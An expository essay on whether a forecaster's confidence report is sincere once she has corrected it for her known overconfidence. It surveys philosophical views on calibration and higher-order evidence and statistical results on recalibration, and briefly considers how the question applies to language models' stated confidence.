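# Sincerity of confidence reports corrected for known overconfidence

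## The question and the terms it needs

A confidence report is a statement of how sure the speaker is of something, such as "I'm 90% sure the bill will pass." People who record these statements and check them against events often find they were too sure, and some then adjust the numbers they give. It isn't obvious what a speaker is reporting when she gives an adjusted number. It could be her own opinion, improved by what she has learned about herself, or a forecast about her that anybody with access to her record could make.

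Suppose someone asks a forecaster whether a bill will pass by June. She reads the news, thinks it over and feels 90% sure that it will. But she knows from her long record of forecasts that when she feels this sure, she is right 70% of the time, so she answers "70%".

There are at least three ways to describe what she did. On the first, revision, her record lowered her degree of belief that the bill will pass from 90% to 70%, and she reported the new figure. On the second, substitution, she is still 90% sure, but she looked up the 70% figure and gave it in place of her own. On the third, the two-state description, she has both an impression of the bill's chances (90%) and a considered view that takes her record into account (70%), and her report matches the considered view but not the impression.

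Some people already draw a distinction similar to the two-state description. The forum post *Independent impressions* distinguishes a person's impression of a topic, before they count other people's opinions as evidence, from their "all-things-considered" belief, which does count them. The post recommends keeping track of both and being comfortable reporting the impression even when the two differ. The correction there comes from other people's judgment rather than the speaker's own record, but the speaker similarly has two numbers and must choose which to report.

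The choice matters to the listener. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976), a review of early research on probability judgments, describes a procedure called external recalibration. An analyst collects an expert's judgments on questions with known answers, fits a model to them, and from then on replaces each number the expert gives with the one the model predicts. Nobody would mistake the analyst's number for the expert's opinion. The forecaster in the example makes this kind of correction to her own number. If her client has also seen her record and lowers her "70%" again, he corrects for the same overconfidence twice.

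### Credence, calibration and the curve

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone with a credence of 0.5 that a coin will land heads is as confident of heads as of tails. The blog post *Credence* explains these numbers by comparing bets. Being 90% sure that Joe is at the party roughly means preferring a bet that he is there to a bet on a roulette wheel that wins 89% of the time, but preferring the wheel if it wins 91% of the time. Because the choice is between two bets rather than between sums of money, a person's wealth and taste for risk don't affect it.

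This suggests a test for the forecaster. After saying "70%", she chooses between a prize if the bill passes and the same prize if a wheel with an 80% chance of winning comes up "win". She should choose the wheel if her credence is 0.7 and the bill if it is 0.9. The test is useful but probably not decisive. Titelbaum's *Precise Credences* recounts how an older school defined a credence as a betting rate and had trouble with people whose bets varied from one occasion to the next. Philosophers now tend to treat betting as one aspect of a credence, alongside its links to a person's other beliefs, intentions and decisions.

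Calibration is the match between how confident someone is in a set of claims and how often those claims are true. A weather forecaster is calibrated at 30% if it rains on 30% of the days for which she gives that figure. Because calibration is a property of a set of judgments, the bill's failure alone wouldn't make 90% a mistake. Lichtenstein and colleagues give the example of a judge who assigns 0.7 to a proposition that turns out false, which proves nothing about calibration. If only 25 of 10,000 independent propositions assigned 0.7 were true, that would be strong evidence of miscalibration. A well-calibrated forecaster may still know little. Where it rains one day in five, a person who says "20%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about which days are more likely to be rainy.

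Overconfidence is a mismatch in one direction, with too few of the propositions true. A person who assigns 0.8 to many statements, of which 70% are true, is overconfident. How large the gap gets depends a great deal on who is judging what:

- In a study of 16,559 economic forecasts made since 1968, reported in The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024), experts were 53% confident on average and right 23% of the time. When they were fully certain, they were right about two times in three.
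- *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* covers thousands of forecasters over three years and puts their overconfidence at only 3%, with the problem worst among the most confident forecasts. Training and teamwork together brought it down to 1%.

A gap of 20 points, like the one in the running example, lies between these and is nothing exotic.

To find her own gap, the forecaster needs a calibration curve, which shows how often her claims at each level of confidence were true. Lichtenstein and colleagues describe four steps for making one: collect many probability judgments on questions with known answers, group them by stated confidence, calculate the share of each group that came true, and plot that share against the group's average confidence. Here is an invented record of twenty forecasts, with the first three steps done.

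| Confidence she felt | Forecasts | Came true | Share true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| 90% | 10 | 7 | 70% |

On the resulting two-point curve, her confidence matches her results at 60% and is 20 points too high at 90%. Subtracting 20 points from every forecast would therefore make her 60% forecasts too low.

Twenty forecasts are too few to rely on, though. A forecaster who was perfectly calibrated at 90% would still get seven or fewer out of ten right about 7% of the time by chance. With a hundred forecasts at that level, chance would almost never produce seventy or fewer right, which is why the example uses a long record.

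*Calibration of a thousand predictions* gives a real example, from a spreadsheet that a blogger kept for four years. Of 630 resolved predictions that were mostly not about the blogger's own behavior, 80 had probabilities close to 70%. Those probabilities added up to 54.88 expected events, and 55 happened. Across eleven such groups, the average error was just under 3 percentage points. Adding 370 predictions about the blogger's own behavior raised the average error to 6.25 points, so one person can need quite different calibration curves for different subjects.

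The record has to be in writing. Lichtenstein and colleagues quote the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who said that people don't naturally group past events by how probable they had judged them, and without that grouping they can't notice if, for example, only half of their 90% predictions came true. People also misremember their predictions in their own favor, recalling higher probabilities than they gave for events that later happened and lower ones for events that didn't.

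Two more terms follow from the curve. Raw confidence is what the forecaster has before any correction for her own unreliability, here 90%. Corrected confidence is the number she gets by adjusting it in the light of the curve, here 70%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* writes the curve as a conditional probability:

PR(*q* | P(*q*) = *x*) = *y*

In words, the objective probability of *q*, given that the person believes *q* to degree *x*, is *y*. For the forecaster, *q* is the proposition that the bill will pass, *x* is 0.9 and *y* is 0.7. Before she corrects her confidence, she believes *q* to degree 0.9, is nearly certain that she does, and thinks it likely that when she is 0.9 sure of such a proposition, it has a 0.7 chance of being true. The dispute is about what happens after this point.

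### Evidence about oneself, and sincerity

The forecaster's record is higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about how well one has judged or can judge a matter, rather than about the matter itself. In the same encyclopedia entry's example, a doctor has just diagnosed an embolism when a colleague points out that she hasn't slept for 36 hours. The lab results are evidence about the patient, while the lost sleep is evidence about how well the doctor can judge them. Such evidence is personal, in that a rested doctor who had reached the same diagnosis from the same results would have no reason to doubt it. Likewise, a second forecaster with a clean record who had read the same news would have no reason to come down from 90%.

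Philosophers disagree about whether higher-order evidence should change a person's view of the original matter, and those who think it should disagree about how. Level-splitting, also called epistemic akrasia, is keeping a belief while also believing that one's evidence may not support it. It is easy to confuse with the two-state description. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence*, a pilot named Aisha correctly works out that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii, then notices that she is at an altitude where thin air impairs reasoning and where pilots get such calculations right only half the time. If she level-splits, she stays confident about the fuel but also thinks that her evidence may well not support that confidence. Her two attitudes are about different things, the fuel and her evidence, whereas a forecaster in two states has two degrees of confidence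 in the same proposition, that the bill will pass.

A report is sincere if it matches the state of mind it expresses, whether or not that state is accurate. A man who believes his train leaves at six, and says so, is sincere even if it left at five. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion*, the philosopher J. L. Austin held that a lie is insincere in the same way as a promise the speaker doesn't mean to keep.

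Sincerity can also mean not intending to mislead, and a statement can be sincere in one sense but not the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief and Assertion* describes someone who truthfully reports that a blue Lincoln Continental was parked outside Mrs Jones's house last night, in order to make the listener infer something false. The speaker believes the report but intends to mislead. The forecaster's case may be the reverse. If substitution is the right description, her number doesn't match her credence, but she presumably gave it because she thought it would serve her listener better than "90%".

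### What her credence should be, what it is, and what she claims

Much of the difficulty comes from confusing separate questions. One, about rationality, is what the forecaster's credence should be, which depends on how much weight a track record deserves against the news about the bill. Another, about psychology, is what her credence is once she has looked at the record. Answering the first doesn't settle the second. The sleepless doctor may accept that she ought to be less sure of the embolism and still find herself just as sure as before. Conversely, if the forecaster misread her record by taking the figure from the wrong row, her credence could still have moved to 0.7, whether or not it should have.

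What she claims depends on what "70%" means. It might be short for "I am 70% sure." It might instead mean that forecasts she feels this way about come true 70% of the time, or that 70% is the best estimate anyone could make from everything she knows, including about herself. Titelbaum notes a prominent view on which statements of probability express the speaker's degree of confidence, but he doubts that every use of "probability" works the same way. If her credence is still 0.9, "I am 70% sure" misdescribes her, but the statement about how often her forecasts come true is correct and she believes it. So the fact that she is still 90% sure doesn't show that she was insincere unless we first establish what she meant.

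### Why the question arises for language models

Several numbers could be taken as a language model's confidence in an answer. One is its token probability, the probability it assigned to the words of the answer when generating them. Another is how often its answers agree when it is given the same question many times. A third is its verbalized confidence, the number it generates when asked how confident it is. These measures may not match. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) compares them for several models that had difficulty with a ten-option multiple-choice test, and on the same questions their stated confidence averaged 25 to 60 percentage points above their token probabilities. Preference tuning, which trains a model on human or model judgments of which answers are better, can also distort a model's internal confidence. A model might give an answer a token probability of 90%,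 be right on 70% of such answers, and report "70%". That report is well calibrated, but if token probability is the measure of internal confidence, it lacks faithfulness, the match between expressed and internal confidence. It might be faithful by another measure. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, ask whether such a report is more than "calibrated rhetoric", which is close to asking whether it is substitution. The model's case is harder than the forecaster's in one respect, because she can at least say that she feels 90% sure. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) treats a model's credence as something that researchers must estimate from its outputs because nobody can read it off the weights, so even the 90% that the model would be correcting is open to dispute.

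## How evidence about one's own reliability should change a credence

If the forecaster's record should lower her credence, there should be a rule for how much, and a reason for that rule. Philosophers have looked for both mainly by studying the case of Aisha, a pilot doing a kind of fuel calculation that people at her altitude get right only half the time. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on higher-order evidence, she knows that her gauges and maps support one answer or the other to degree 0.99. She is at risk of hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen, but can't tell whether she is impaired because hypoxia leaves people feeling clear-headed.

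Many people have the intuition that her credence should fall to 0.5. Schoenfield (2015), in *A Dilemma for Calibrationism*, points out that anyone who shares this intuition would probably also say 0.55 if pilots were right 55% of the time, and 0.6 if they were right 60% of the time. That suggests the general rule that a person's credence should equal her expected reliability, meaning the probability she should assign to having judged the matter correctly. Philosophers call this view calibrationism.

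It is odd that Aisha's altitude matters at all, though, because it neither counts against her conclusion, as seeing a fuel leak would, nor stops her readings from supporting it, as learning that the gauge was broken would. Ye (2022) still defends calibrationism in *Higher-Order Evidence and Calibrationism*, comparing evidence to a knife. You shouldn't use a broken knife, or a good one after being diagnosed with a brain disease that makes your hands shake, even if the diagnosis later turns out to be wrong. Likewise, Aisha should set her readings aside while she has reason to think that she can't use them properly.

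The forecaster also has to set aside the reasons for her forecast when she estimates her own reliability. Schoenfield imagines a cocky pilot who accepts that pilots at this height are right only half the time. He calculates that he has enough fuel, then reasons that since he does have enough, this must be one of the times when he is right. Calibrationists block this move with a principle called Independence, which requires a person to estimate her reliability without relying on the reasoning she is assessing. So the forecaster can't dismiss her record by pointing to the news that made her 90% sure.

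### Roush's rule

Roush, in *Second Guessing*, derives a rule of this kind from more widely accepted principles. Her example is an eyewitness who is 0.95 sure that John is the murderer and then learns that psychologists have found confident eyewitnesses to be overconfident. If the eyewitness should lower her credence, she seems to violate a principle called Self-Respect:

P(*q* | P(*q*) = *x*) = *x*

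Your credence in *q*, on the supposition that your credence in *q* is *x*, should be *x*. This is hard to deny if all you have noticed is how confident you are. But some philosophers have endorsed an unrestricted version, which holds whatever else you learn about the relevant probabilities. Roush keeps the restricted principle and rejects the unrestricted one, because the eyewitness has also learned how often people as confident as she is are right.

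To find out what her credence should be, Roush puts that extra information into the condition, using the calibration curve:

P(*q* | P(*q*) = *x* and PR(*q* | P(*q*) = *x*) = *y*) = ?

The condition has two parts: my credence in *q* is *x*, and when my credence in *q* is *x*, the objective probability of *q* is *y*. Together they suggest that the objective probability of *q* is *y*. Roush then applies the Principal Principle, which comes from the philosopher David Lewis. It requires your credence in something to match what you take its chance to be, so if you think a coin has a 0.5 chance of landing heads, your credence in heads should be 0.5. Roush extends it from chance to any kind of objective probability, and the missing value is then *y*:

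P(*q* | P(*q*) = *x* and PR(*q* | P(*q*) = *x*) = *y*) = *y*

She calls this rule Cal. Given that the forecaster is 90% sure the bill will pass (*x* = 0.9) and that such confidence goes with a 0.7 chance of being right (*y* = 0.7), her credence that it will pass should be 0.7.

"My credence in *q* is *x*" and "when my credence in *q* is *x*, the probability of *q* is *y*" don't strictly imply that the probability of *q* is *y*, unless it is also objectively probable that my credence is *x*. Roush (2017), in *Bayesian Re-Calibration*, avoids this gap with a variant of the Principal Principle on which your credence in *q* should be *y* if *B* is true and the objective probability of *q* given *B* is *y*. Cal follows directly when *B* is "my credence in *q* is *x*".

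The Principal Principle also has exceptions. Someone who has already seen the coin land heads shouldn't stay at 0.5, because what she saw bears on the result more directly than the chance does. A critic might object that the forecaster is in the same position because she has read the news about the bill. But Roush's rule takes the news into account, since the news made her 90% sure and that figure determines which point on the curve applies. If the same news had left her 60% sure, the invented record in the previous section would also have given her 60%, so she would have had nothing to correct.

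Cal relates credences that a person has at one time. To get a rule for changing them, Roush adds conditionalization, the standard Bayesian rule that when you learn something, your new credence should be the one you previously had on the supposition that it was true. She calls the resulting rule Re-Cal. Under Re-Cal, when the forecaster takes in both her own confidence and her curve, she should lower her credence in the bill from 0.9 to 0.7. (Whether she should then look up 0.7 on the curve and correct again is a separate problem.) Someone who learned that she was underconfident would have to raise her credence.

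Roush's rules apply only to people who are at least slightly unsure of their own credences or their own curves. This is because supposing something you are already certain of changes nothing. If the forecaster were completely certain both that her credence in the bill was 0.9 and that her curve gave 0.7, her credence on those suppositions would still be 0.9, but Cal requires 0.7. Roush doesn't think this is much of a limitation because, in her view, a person's degree of belief is an empirical matter, like the number of people who have swine flu, and rationality doesn't require perfect knowledge of it.

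### When the curve itself is uncertain

Real calibration curves are uncertain by much more than that. Roush's 2017 paper deals with this by using Jeffrey conditionalization, a form of updating for evidence that one isn't sure of. The new credence is a weighted average:

new credence = (trust in the curve × credence if it is right) + (doubt about the curve × credence if it is wrong)

Suppose a forecaster is 90% confident in a claim, but her calibration curve shows that claims she holds at 90% turn out true 70% of the time. If she is 80% sure that the curve is right at that level, and would keep her 90% if it were wrong, her new credence should be 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.9, or 0.74.

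Doubt about the curve can move her credence toward her original 90% or away from it, depending on what she would think if the curve were wrong. If she would keep 90%, she is assuming that she is perfectly calibrated whenever the curve is wrong. If she had no idea how far off she might be, or in which direction, the true probability could be anywhere from 0 to 1, and she would use the average, 0.5. Her credence would then be 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.66, which is lower than the 0.7 she would have if she trusted the curve completely.

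Roush makes the second assumption in her example of a pilot who is 99% sure about her fuel and then thinks there is a 50% chance that hypoxia has made her unreliable. The pilot's credence should fall to 0.99 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.745. With a 70% chance of unreliability, it should fall to about 0.65, and with a 40% chance, to about 0.8.

Aisha's credence was supposed to fall to 0.5, but the two results don't conflict, because "50%" means different things in the two cases. Roush supposes that half of the people at that altitude get hypoxia, so the pilot may be well. In Aisha's case, 50% is the share of calculations that pilots at that altitude get right, whether or not they have hypoxia. A track record like the forecaster's also gives an overall success rate, since it includes both her good days and her bad ones.

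### Anton and Ana

Calibrationists disagree about how much a person's original evidence should still count once she knows how reliable she is. Roger White discussed a rule that leaves this evidence out, which Sliwa and Horowitz call guess calibration in *Respecting All The Evidence*. Under this rule, if you conclude *p* from any evidence, your credence in *p* should equal your prior expected reliability about *p*. "Prior" means you estimate your reliability independently of the conclusion you have just reached. If you aren't sure how reliable you are, you average the possible levels, weighted by how likely you think each one is. The idea is to treat your own judgment as you would a thermometer. Steel (2015) defends a similar position in a dissertation, arguing that people should adjust their confidence to the higher-order evidence alone.

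Guess calibration is cruder than Cal because it uses only the conclusion and ignores how confident the person was. In the invented record, the forecaster was right in thirteen of twenty forecasts, so on a plain reading of the rule she should be 65% confident in every forecast, including the ones that felt like 60%. She would get the same answer as Cal only if she measured her reliability separately for each level of confidence.

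Sliwa and Horowitz raise a different objection. Anton, an anesthesiologist, studies complicated medical evidence about whether a patient needs dose A or dose B, and correctly becomes confident in B. Then the hospital's chef confesses that he put reason-distorting mushrooms in Anton's frittata, and says that doctors affected by them choose the right dose only 60% of the time. (The mushrooms were ordinary porcini, but neither man knows that.) Anton's colleague, whom later discussions call Ana, studied the same evidence, wrongly concluded that A was right, and hears the same confession. Guess calibration implies that Anton should be 0.6 confident in B and Ana 0.6 confident in A, and that both would then be fully rational. Sliwa and Horowitz think this can't be right, because Ana misread the evidence and Anton didn't.

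They strengthen the point with a person who has never made a mistake in reasoning and has no reason to expect one today. Her evidence supports some claim to degree 0.8, but she misreads it and becomes 0.8 confident that the claim is false. Guess calibration implies that she is rational too, although only her good record supports her belief.

Their alternative, quoted in Roush's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on epistemic self-doubt, is evidential calibration: when your evidence favors *q* over not-*q*, your credence in *q* should equal the prior expected reliability of your educated guess that *q*. The evidence really favors B, so Anton and Ana should both be 0.6 confident in B, even though Ana concluded A.

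Roush objects that Ana can't follow this rule. She knows that she chose A and that doctors in her condition are right 60% of the time. Neither fact shows her that the evidence favors B, and if she could have seen that from the evidence, she wouldn't have chosen A. Cal avoids this problem by starting from the credence that Ana actually has, but its result is close to the one that Sliwa and Horowitz object to. Under Cal, if Ana was as sure of A as Anton was of B, and they have the same calibration curve, they should end up equally confident in opposite doses. A defender of Cal can still say that Ana went wrong earlier, if her confidence in A didn't fit her other credences, but can't fault her response to the chef.

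If the forecaster has badly misread the news, she is in Ana's position without knowing it. Under evidential calibration, her credence that the bill will pass should be 0.7 only if the news favors passage. If the news favors failure, she should be 0.7 confident that the bill will fail, and so 0.3 confident that it will pass.

### Schoenfield's dilemma

Schoenfield argues that neither version of calibrationism is acceptable as it stands. (She calls them J-calibrationism, for judgment, and E-calibrationism, for evidence, but they are essentially guess and evidential calibration.)

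Her objection to guess calibration is that it makes rational confidence too easy to achieve. Someone with a good record on a kind of question has high expected reliability, and the rule then makes it rational for them to be highly confident in their conclusion, whatever it is. Suppose a woman is good at simple reasoning about coins. She sees a coin land heads 100 times in a row and concludes that the next toss will be tails. Under guess calibration, she is rational to be confident of tails. Requiring people to have positive reasons for trusting themselves doesn't help, because most people have plenty of such reasons for ordinary judgments, including this one.

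A calibrationist might say instead that matching your credence to your reliability is necessary for being rational but not sufficient. Then someone who has misjudged her evidence, like Ana, may have no rational credence available. Schoenfield shows how strange this is with a pilot who is 60% reliable and whose evidence settles whether she has enough fuel. The pilot originally judged that she had enough. If lowering her credence is rational only when that judgment was correct, then turning back can be rational only if she has enough fuel to keep going, and a pilot who wanted a good weekend in Hawaii would have no reason to care about being rational in that sense.

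Evidential calibration avoids this but gives up the main reason for being a calibrationist. If a thermometer that is 50% reliable reads 53 degrees, you should be 50% confident that it is 53 degrees, not 50% confident in whatever the temperature really is. Likewise, Ana's 60% is the probability that a dose is right given that she has chosen it, so it is hard to see why she should be 60% confident in the dose she rejected.

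Schoenfield also gives an example similar to the forecaster's. A parent has a credence of 0.8 that his child will win a dance competition, then learns that his credences about his children have always been 0.2 too high. If the rule is to subtract 0.2 from whatever the evidence supports, he can reason that his evidence really supports 0.6, so his credence should be 0.4. That is plainly wrong, because he has corrected for the same bias twice. The correction has to apply to his original credence, as it does in Cal.

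Schoenfield's proposed solution is to treat calibration as a principle of reasoning, which tells a person what steps of thought to take. Another such principle is "if you believe *p*, and believe that *q* follows from *p*, believe *q*." A person can apply it to a hunch or a mistaken judgment, so following it doesn't guarantee that the resulting belief fits the evidence. Guess calibration works well as a principle of this kind. Going from 90% to 70% would be good reasoning for the forecaster, although an observer who knew that the news supported 90% could still say that her evidence justified a credence of 90%. Schoenfield accepts that the two assessments may conflict, because one guides a person's thinking and the other evaluates the outcome. The question of what the forecaster's credence should be therefore has two answers, 70% and 90%, and only the first is useful to her while she is deciding.

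Ye keeps calibrationism as a view about rational credence but revises it into Evidence-Discounting Calibrationism, which Ye argues avoids the difficulties of the traditional version. Ye gives a chapter each to two of these difficulties, that calibrationists ignore evidence and that their rule conflicts with conditionalization. The new name suggests giving suspect evidence less weight without ignoring it completely, which would be a natural reply to the first difficulty. But such a rule would still have to handle Ana's case. If the discounted evidence is supposed to count in the direction it really points, she can't tell which direction that is, and if it counts in the direction she thinks it points, her mistake counts in favor of A.

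### The case for following the first-order evidence

Other philosophers think all of this starts from a mistake, and that Aisha should stay confident that she has enough fuel. Their best argument is easiest to see if her readings entail that she does. When she learns her altitude, she gains evidence and loses none, so her total evidence still entails that she has enough. Rationality requires people to believe what their evidence entails. If rationality also requires Aisha to suspend judgment, it requires her to break one of its own requirements.

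According to the encyclopedia's entry on higher-order evidence, Maria Lasonen-Aarnio considered several ways for calibrationists to escape the problem and rejected them all. They could write exceptions for self-doubt into the rules of rationality, but a person can get evidence that she has misapplied the exceptions too. They could rank the rules, but she can also doubt her use of the ranking. Or they could propose a single master rule that gives the right response to every situation. That rule would be too complex for anyone to grasp, and if self-doubt can't defeat it, it is unclear why self-doubt should defeat the simpler rule that Aisha was already following. Roush's entry reports a related point from Allen Coates and Brian Weatherson, that a norm doesn't stop applying to someone just because she has evidence that she has failed to follow it.

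Another argument is that people who always read their evidence correctly would be less accurate if they adjusted for evidence of their own unreliability, because doing so could only move them away from what the rest of their evidence supports. Horowitz and Schoenfield have both pointed this out, though neither thinks it settles the matter.

These arguments lead to two different positions:

- **Level-splitting**, which Lasonen-Aarnio, Coates and Weatherson have defended. Aisha should be confident that she has enough fuel, because of her readings, and should also doubt that her readings support this, because of her altitude.
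- **Steadfast views**, on which she should be confident about both. Tom Kelly tentatively supported this in 2005, in work on disagreement, but later moved to a more moderate view that gives weight to both kinds of evidence. Michael Titelbaum argues for a nearby position, that "mistakes about rationality are mistakes of rationality".

The main objection to level-splitting is Sophie Horowitz's argument from bootstrapping, which means using one's own beliefs to certify one's own reliability. Suppose Aisha is in the same situation on many flights and stays confident in her answer each time. She could then check her answers against her beliefs about the fuel, find that they matched every time, and conclude that hypoxia doesn't affect her. This is absurd, since she has only compared her answers with her own opinion. Even on a single flight, she would have to think that she had reached a true conclusion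 that her evidence may not support, and so had probably been lucky, possibly because of hypoxia.

A steadfast pilot dismisses the warning immediately, without needing a series of flights. Kelly has argued that dogmatism in such cases isn't always irrational. But it seems irresponsible for Aisha to set off for Hawaii with a plane full of passengers, and it is unclear what would be wrong with doing so if her confidence were rational.

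The forecaster can't bootstrap in this way, because her record comes from bills that did or didn't pass. But she has a similar problem with forecasts that are still open. If she is 90% sure of each of ten bills, she should expect nine to pass. If she also accepts that seven in ten forecasts like these come true, she should expect seven. She can believe both only if she thinks these ten forecasts are more reliable than her usual ones, and her only grounds for that are the ten judgments in question. Her sense that the news about these bills is strong enough to justify 90% doesn't give her further grounds, because the news seemed just as strong in the past, when she was wrong three times in ten.

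This makes level-splitting much harder to defend for the forecaster than for Aisha. Aisha's two attitudes can at least be consistent, because they are about different things. But the forecaster's record and her credences in the ten bills are both about how often her forecasts come true.

Calibrationists have less trouble here. If Anton is never more than 0.6 confident in his chosen dose, he can't use his confidence to build up a perfect record. Roush agrees that evidential calibration prevents this, but thinks it is unclear whether the rule also prevents it for someone who starts with no evidence about her reliability.

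Bootstrapping doesn't show that level-splitting is always wrong. In a case from Timothy Williamson, Chloe looks at a clock with no markings, whose only hand jumps from minute to minute, and tries to tell whether it points to 19, 20 or 21. If it points to 20, she should be most confident in 20 and somewhat less confident in the other two. But she can work out that if the hand is at 19 or 21, she should be less confident in 20 than she is. So she knows that her confidence in 20 isn't too low and may well be too high, but many philosophers think she should keep it. On Adam Elga's account, this is acceptable because Chloe can predict that the rational credence will diverge from the truth. That defense isn't available to the forecaster, because she has learned that her confidence is a poor guide to the truth.

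Some defenders of first-order evidence accept that a person who ignores her record is at fault, but don't think the fault is in her belief. Lasonen-Aarnio has more recently argued that Aisha's confidence may be exactly what her evidence supports and yet show a disposition that will often lead her astray. Schoenfield, in later work, separates the best plan to follow from the best plan to make. If you have to leave the house at 10:30 but always run late, the best plan to follow is to leave at 10:30, while the best plan to make is to leave at 10. David Christensen thinks that Aisha faces conflicting requirements, but that reducing her confidence is still the best response. All three can agree that a forecaster with this record would do well to adopt a policy of lowering her 90% forecasts.

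### What the forecaster's credence should be

| View | Her credence that the bill will pass |
| --- | --- |
| Re-Cal, curve certain or nearly so | 0.7 |
| Re-Cal, 80% trust in the curve, 0.9 otherwise | 0.74 |
| Guess calibration | 0.7, if she counts only the forecasts she felt 90% sure of |
| Evidential calibration | 0.7 if the news favors passage, 0.3 if it favors failure |
| Calibration as a principle of reasoning | She should reason her way to 0.7, though the news may support another figure |
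| Level-splitting | Whatever the news supports, along with doubt that she has read it correctly |
| Steadfast views | Whatever the news supports, with no such doubt |

The last two rows don't list 0.9 because level-splitters and steadfast philosophers would have her keep that credence only if the news really supports it, and her feeling 90% sure doesn't show that it does. If she tends to be overconfident because she reads too much into the news, the news may well support something close to 0.7, and both groups would want her credence to be roughly the one Re-Cal gives. They disagree with the calibrationists mainly about the occasions when she has read strong news correctly, and she can't tell which occasions those are.

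## When correcting by a track record goes wrong

Several of these views have the forecaster lower her confidence from 90% to about 70%. In effect, she treats her calibration curve as a function *f*, with *f*(0.9) = 0.7, and replaces a credence *x* with *f*(*x*). If she does this to all of her credences, they no longer add up as probabilities should. Even if she corrects only her forecast for one bill, it isn't obvious that she can coherently distrust her own opinion, that she should correct it only once, or that her record is a good guide to this forecast.

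### Why one curve can't correct everything

Suppose a committee will choose exactly one of ten bills to debate first, and the forecaster has no idea which. For each bill, she is 0.1 sure that the committee will choose it and 0.9 sure that it won't. If a correction lowers every 0.9 to 0.7, it also raises every 0.1 to 0.3. Her credences in the ten bills then add up to 3, when they should add up to 1.

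Kadane and Fischhoff (2013), in *A cautionary note on global recalibration*, prove that the trouble isn't specific to these numbers. They make four assumptions:

- The correction depends only on the number, so everything at 0.9 gets the same new value.
- The original credences obey the laws of probability.
- The corrected credences obey them too.
- There are enough equally likely outcomes to work with.

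If exactly one of *n* equally likely outcomes will happen, each starts at 1/*n* and moves to *f*(1/*n*). The corrected credences have to add up to 1, so *n* × *f*(1/*n*) = 1 and *f*(1/*n*) = 1/*n*. With ten bills, 0.1 has to stay at 0.1. The claim that the committee will choose one of the first nine bills starts at 0.9. Its corrected value has to equal the sum of the nine bills' corrected values, 9 × 0.1, so it has to stay at 0.9. In general, *f*(*k*/*n*) = *k*/*n*, and the only correction that meets all four conditions changes nothing.

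The assumption about equally likely outcomes is easy to meet, because anyone with a smooth probability distribution over some quantity, such as tomorrow's temperature, can divide it into any number of equally likely ranges.

The assumption that the correction depends only on the number is the easiest to give up. Kadane and Fischhoff describe a weather forecaster who predicts rain too often. He can lower an 80% chance of rain to 70% and raise the matching chance of no rain from 20% to 30%. He can't lower every 80% to 70%, and he wouldn't want to, because his 80% forecasts of no rain are probably too low already. They also consider someone who gives ranges that she thinks have a 50% chance of containing the true value, but makes them too narrow. "Inside the range" and "outside the range" both start at 0.5, but the first needs to go down and the second needs to go up.

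The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld, who published an early version of the theorem in 1985, concluded that a survey of someone's calibration is useless for correcting her unless it takes account of how the questions are connected. The forecaster can see why if she is 0.9 sure of each of two unrelated bills. Her credence that both will pass is 0.81. If she corrects each bill to 0.7, that falls to 0.49. But if she looked up 0.81 directly on her curve, she would get something between 0.6 and 0.7. She should correct her forecasts for individual bills and work out the combinations from those. (Temperature scaling, a correction for language models that a later section describes, avoids the theorem by adjusting a whole set of options together so that they still add up to 1.)

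None of this rules out Cal, Roush's rule for moving from *x* to *y*. Her *y* is the probability of a particular proposition given a person's confidence in it, and the rule does not require *y* to be the same for everything that person believes to degree 0.9.

Kadane and Fischhoff conclude that if someone's answers can be corrected by a rule that depends only on the number given, and the results are coherent, then the original answers weren't probabilities. They may just have been responses on a scale that looked like a probability scale. Studies of calibration rarely check for this. The forecaster's 90% might likewise be a reading of how sure she felt rather than a credence. But the theorem can't establish that, because a correction limited to the passage of bills is possible whether or not her 90% was a credence.

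### Whether she can coherently expect to be wrong more often

It was already hard for the forecaster to be 0.9 sure of each of ten bills while expecting only seven to pass, and statisticians have proved results that make this look even harder.

In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Dawid considers a weather forecaster who gives a chance of rain every day, knowing how all his earlier forecasts turned out. Each forecast is his best estimate given everything he knows, including his past mistakes. He therefore expects an error of zero on average for the next forecast, whatever has happened so far, and over time the errors should cancel out. Dawid proves that a coherent forecaster must give probability 1 to being calibrated in the long run. This holds for any infinite set of days he picks without using their results, such as all the days on which he says "90%".

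So this forecaster can't learn anything from a bad record. Suppose he has said "90%" a hundred times and been right seventy times. If his forecasts were right, the chance of doing that badly was about one in 40 million, but he must still call it bad luck. He can't justify a correction by saying 90% was his view before he saw the record and 70% is his view afterward, because he had the record all along. If it gave him a reason to lower his forecasts, he should already have lowered them.

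Dawid found this conclusion hard to accept, because coherence seemed to require forecasters to be certain that they are well calibrated, and no realistic forecaster is. He thought that a person should treat his own opinions as he would a statistical forecasting system, using them while they work and modifying them when they clearly don't. He admitted that this was incoherent and might not produce better forecasts. *The calibration question* (1984) treats bad results more leniently, proposing that a person could attribute them to luck but must weigh this against his sense of how inadequate his knowledge is. Seidenfeld concluded that long-run calibration gives no reason to prefer one coherent person's opinions to another's, since anyone who is coherent and gets feedback is almost sure of having it.

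Kadane, in a comment printed with Dawid's paper, didn't find the theorem unreasonable but doubted that anyone could have the opinions it describes. The forecaster would need a perfect memory, and he would need to have anticipated every piece of news that might affect his forecasts, including new meteorological theories, and decided how to respond to each.

This is probably the best answer for the forecaster with the bill. She read the news and arrived at 90% without consulting her record, so when she corrects that figure she is adding evidence she had left out, whereas Dawid's forecaster has no such evidence to add.

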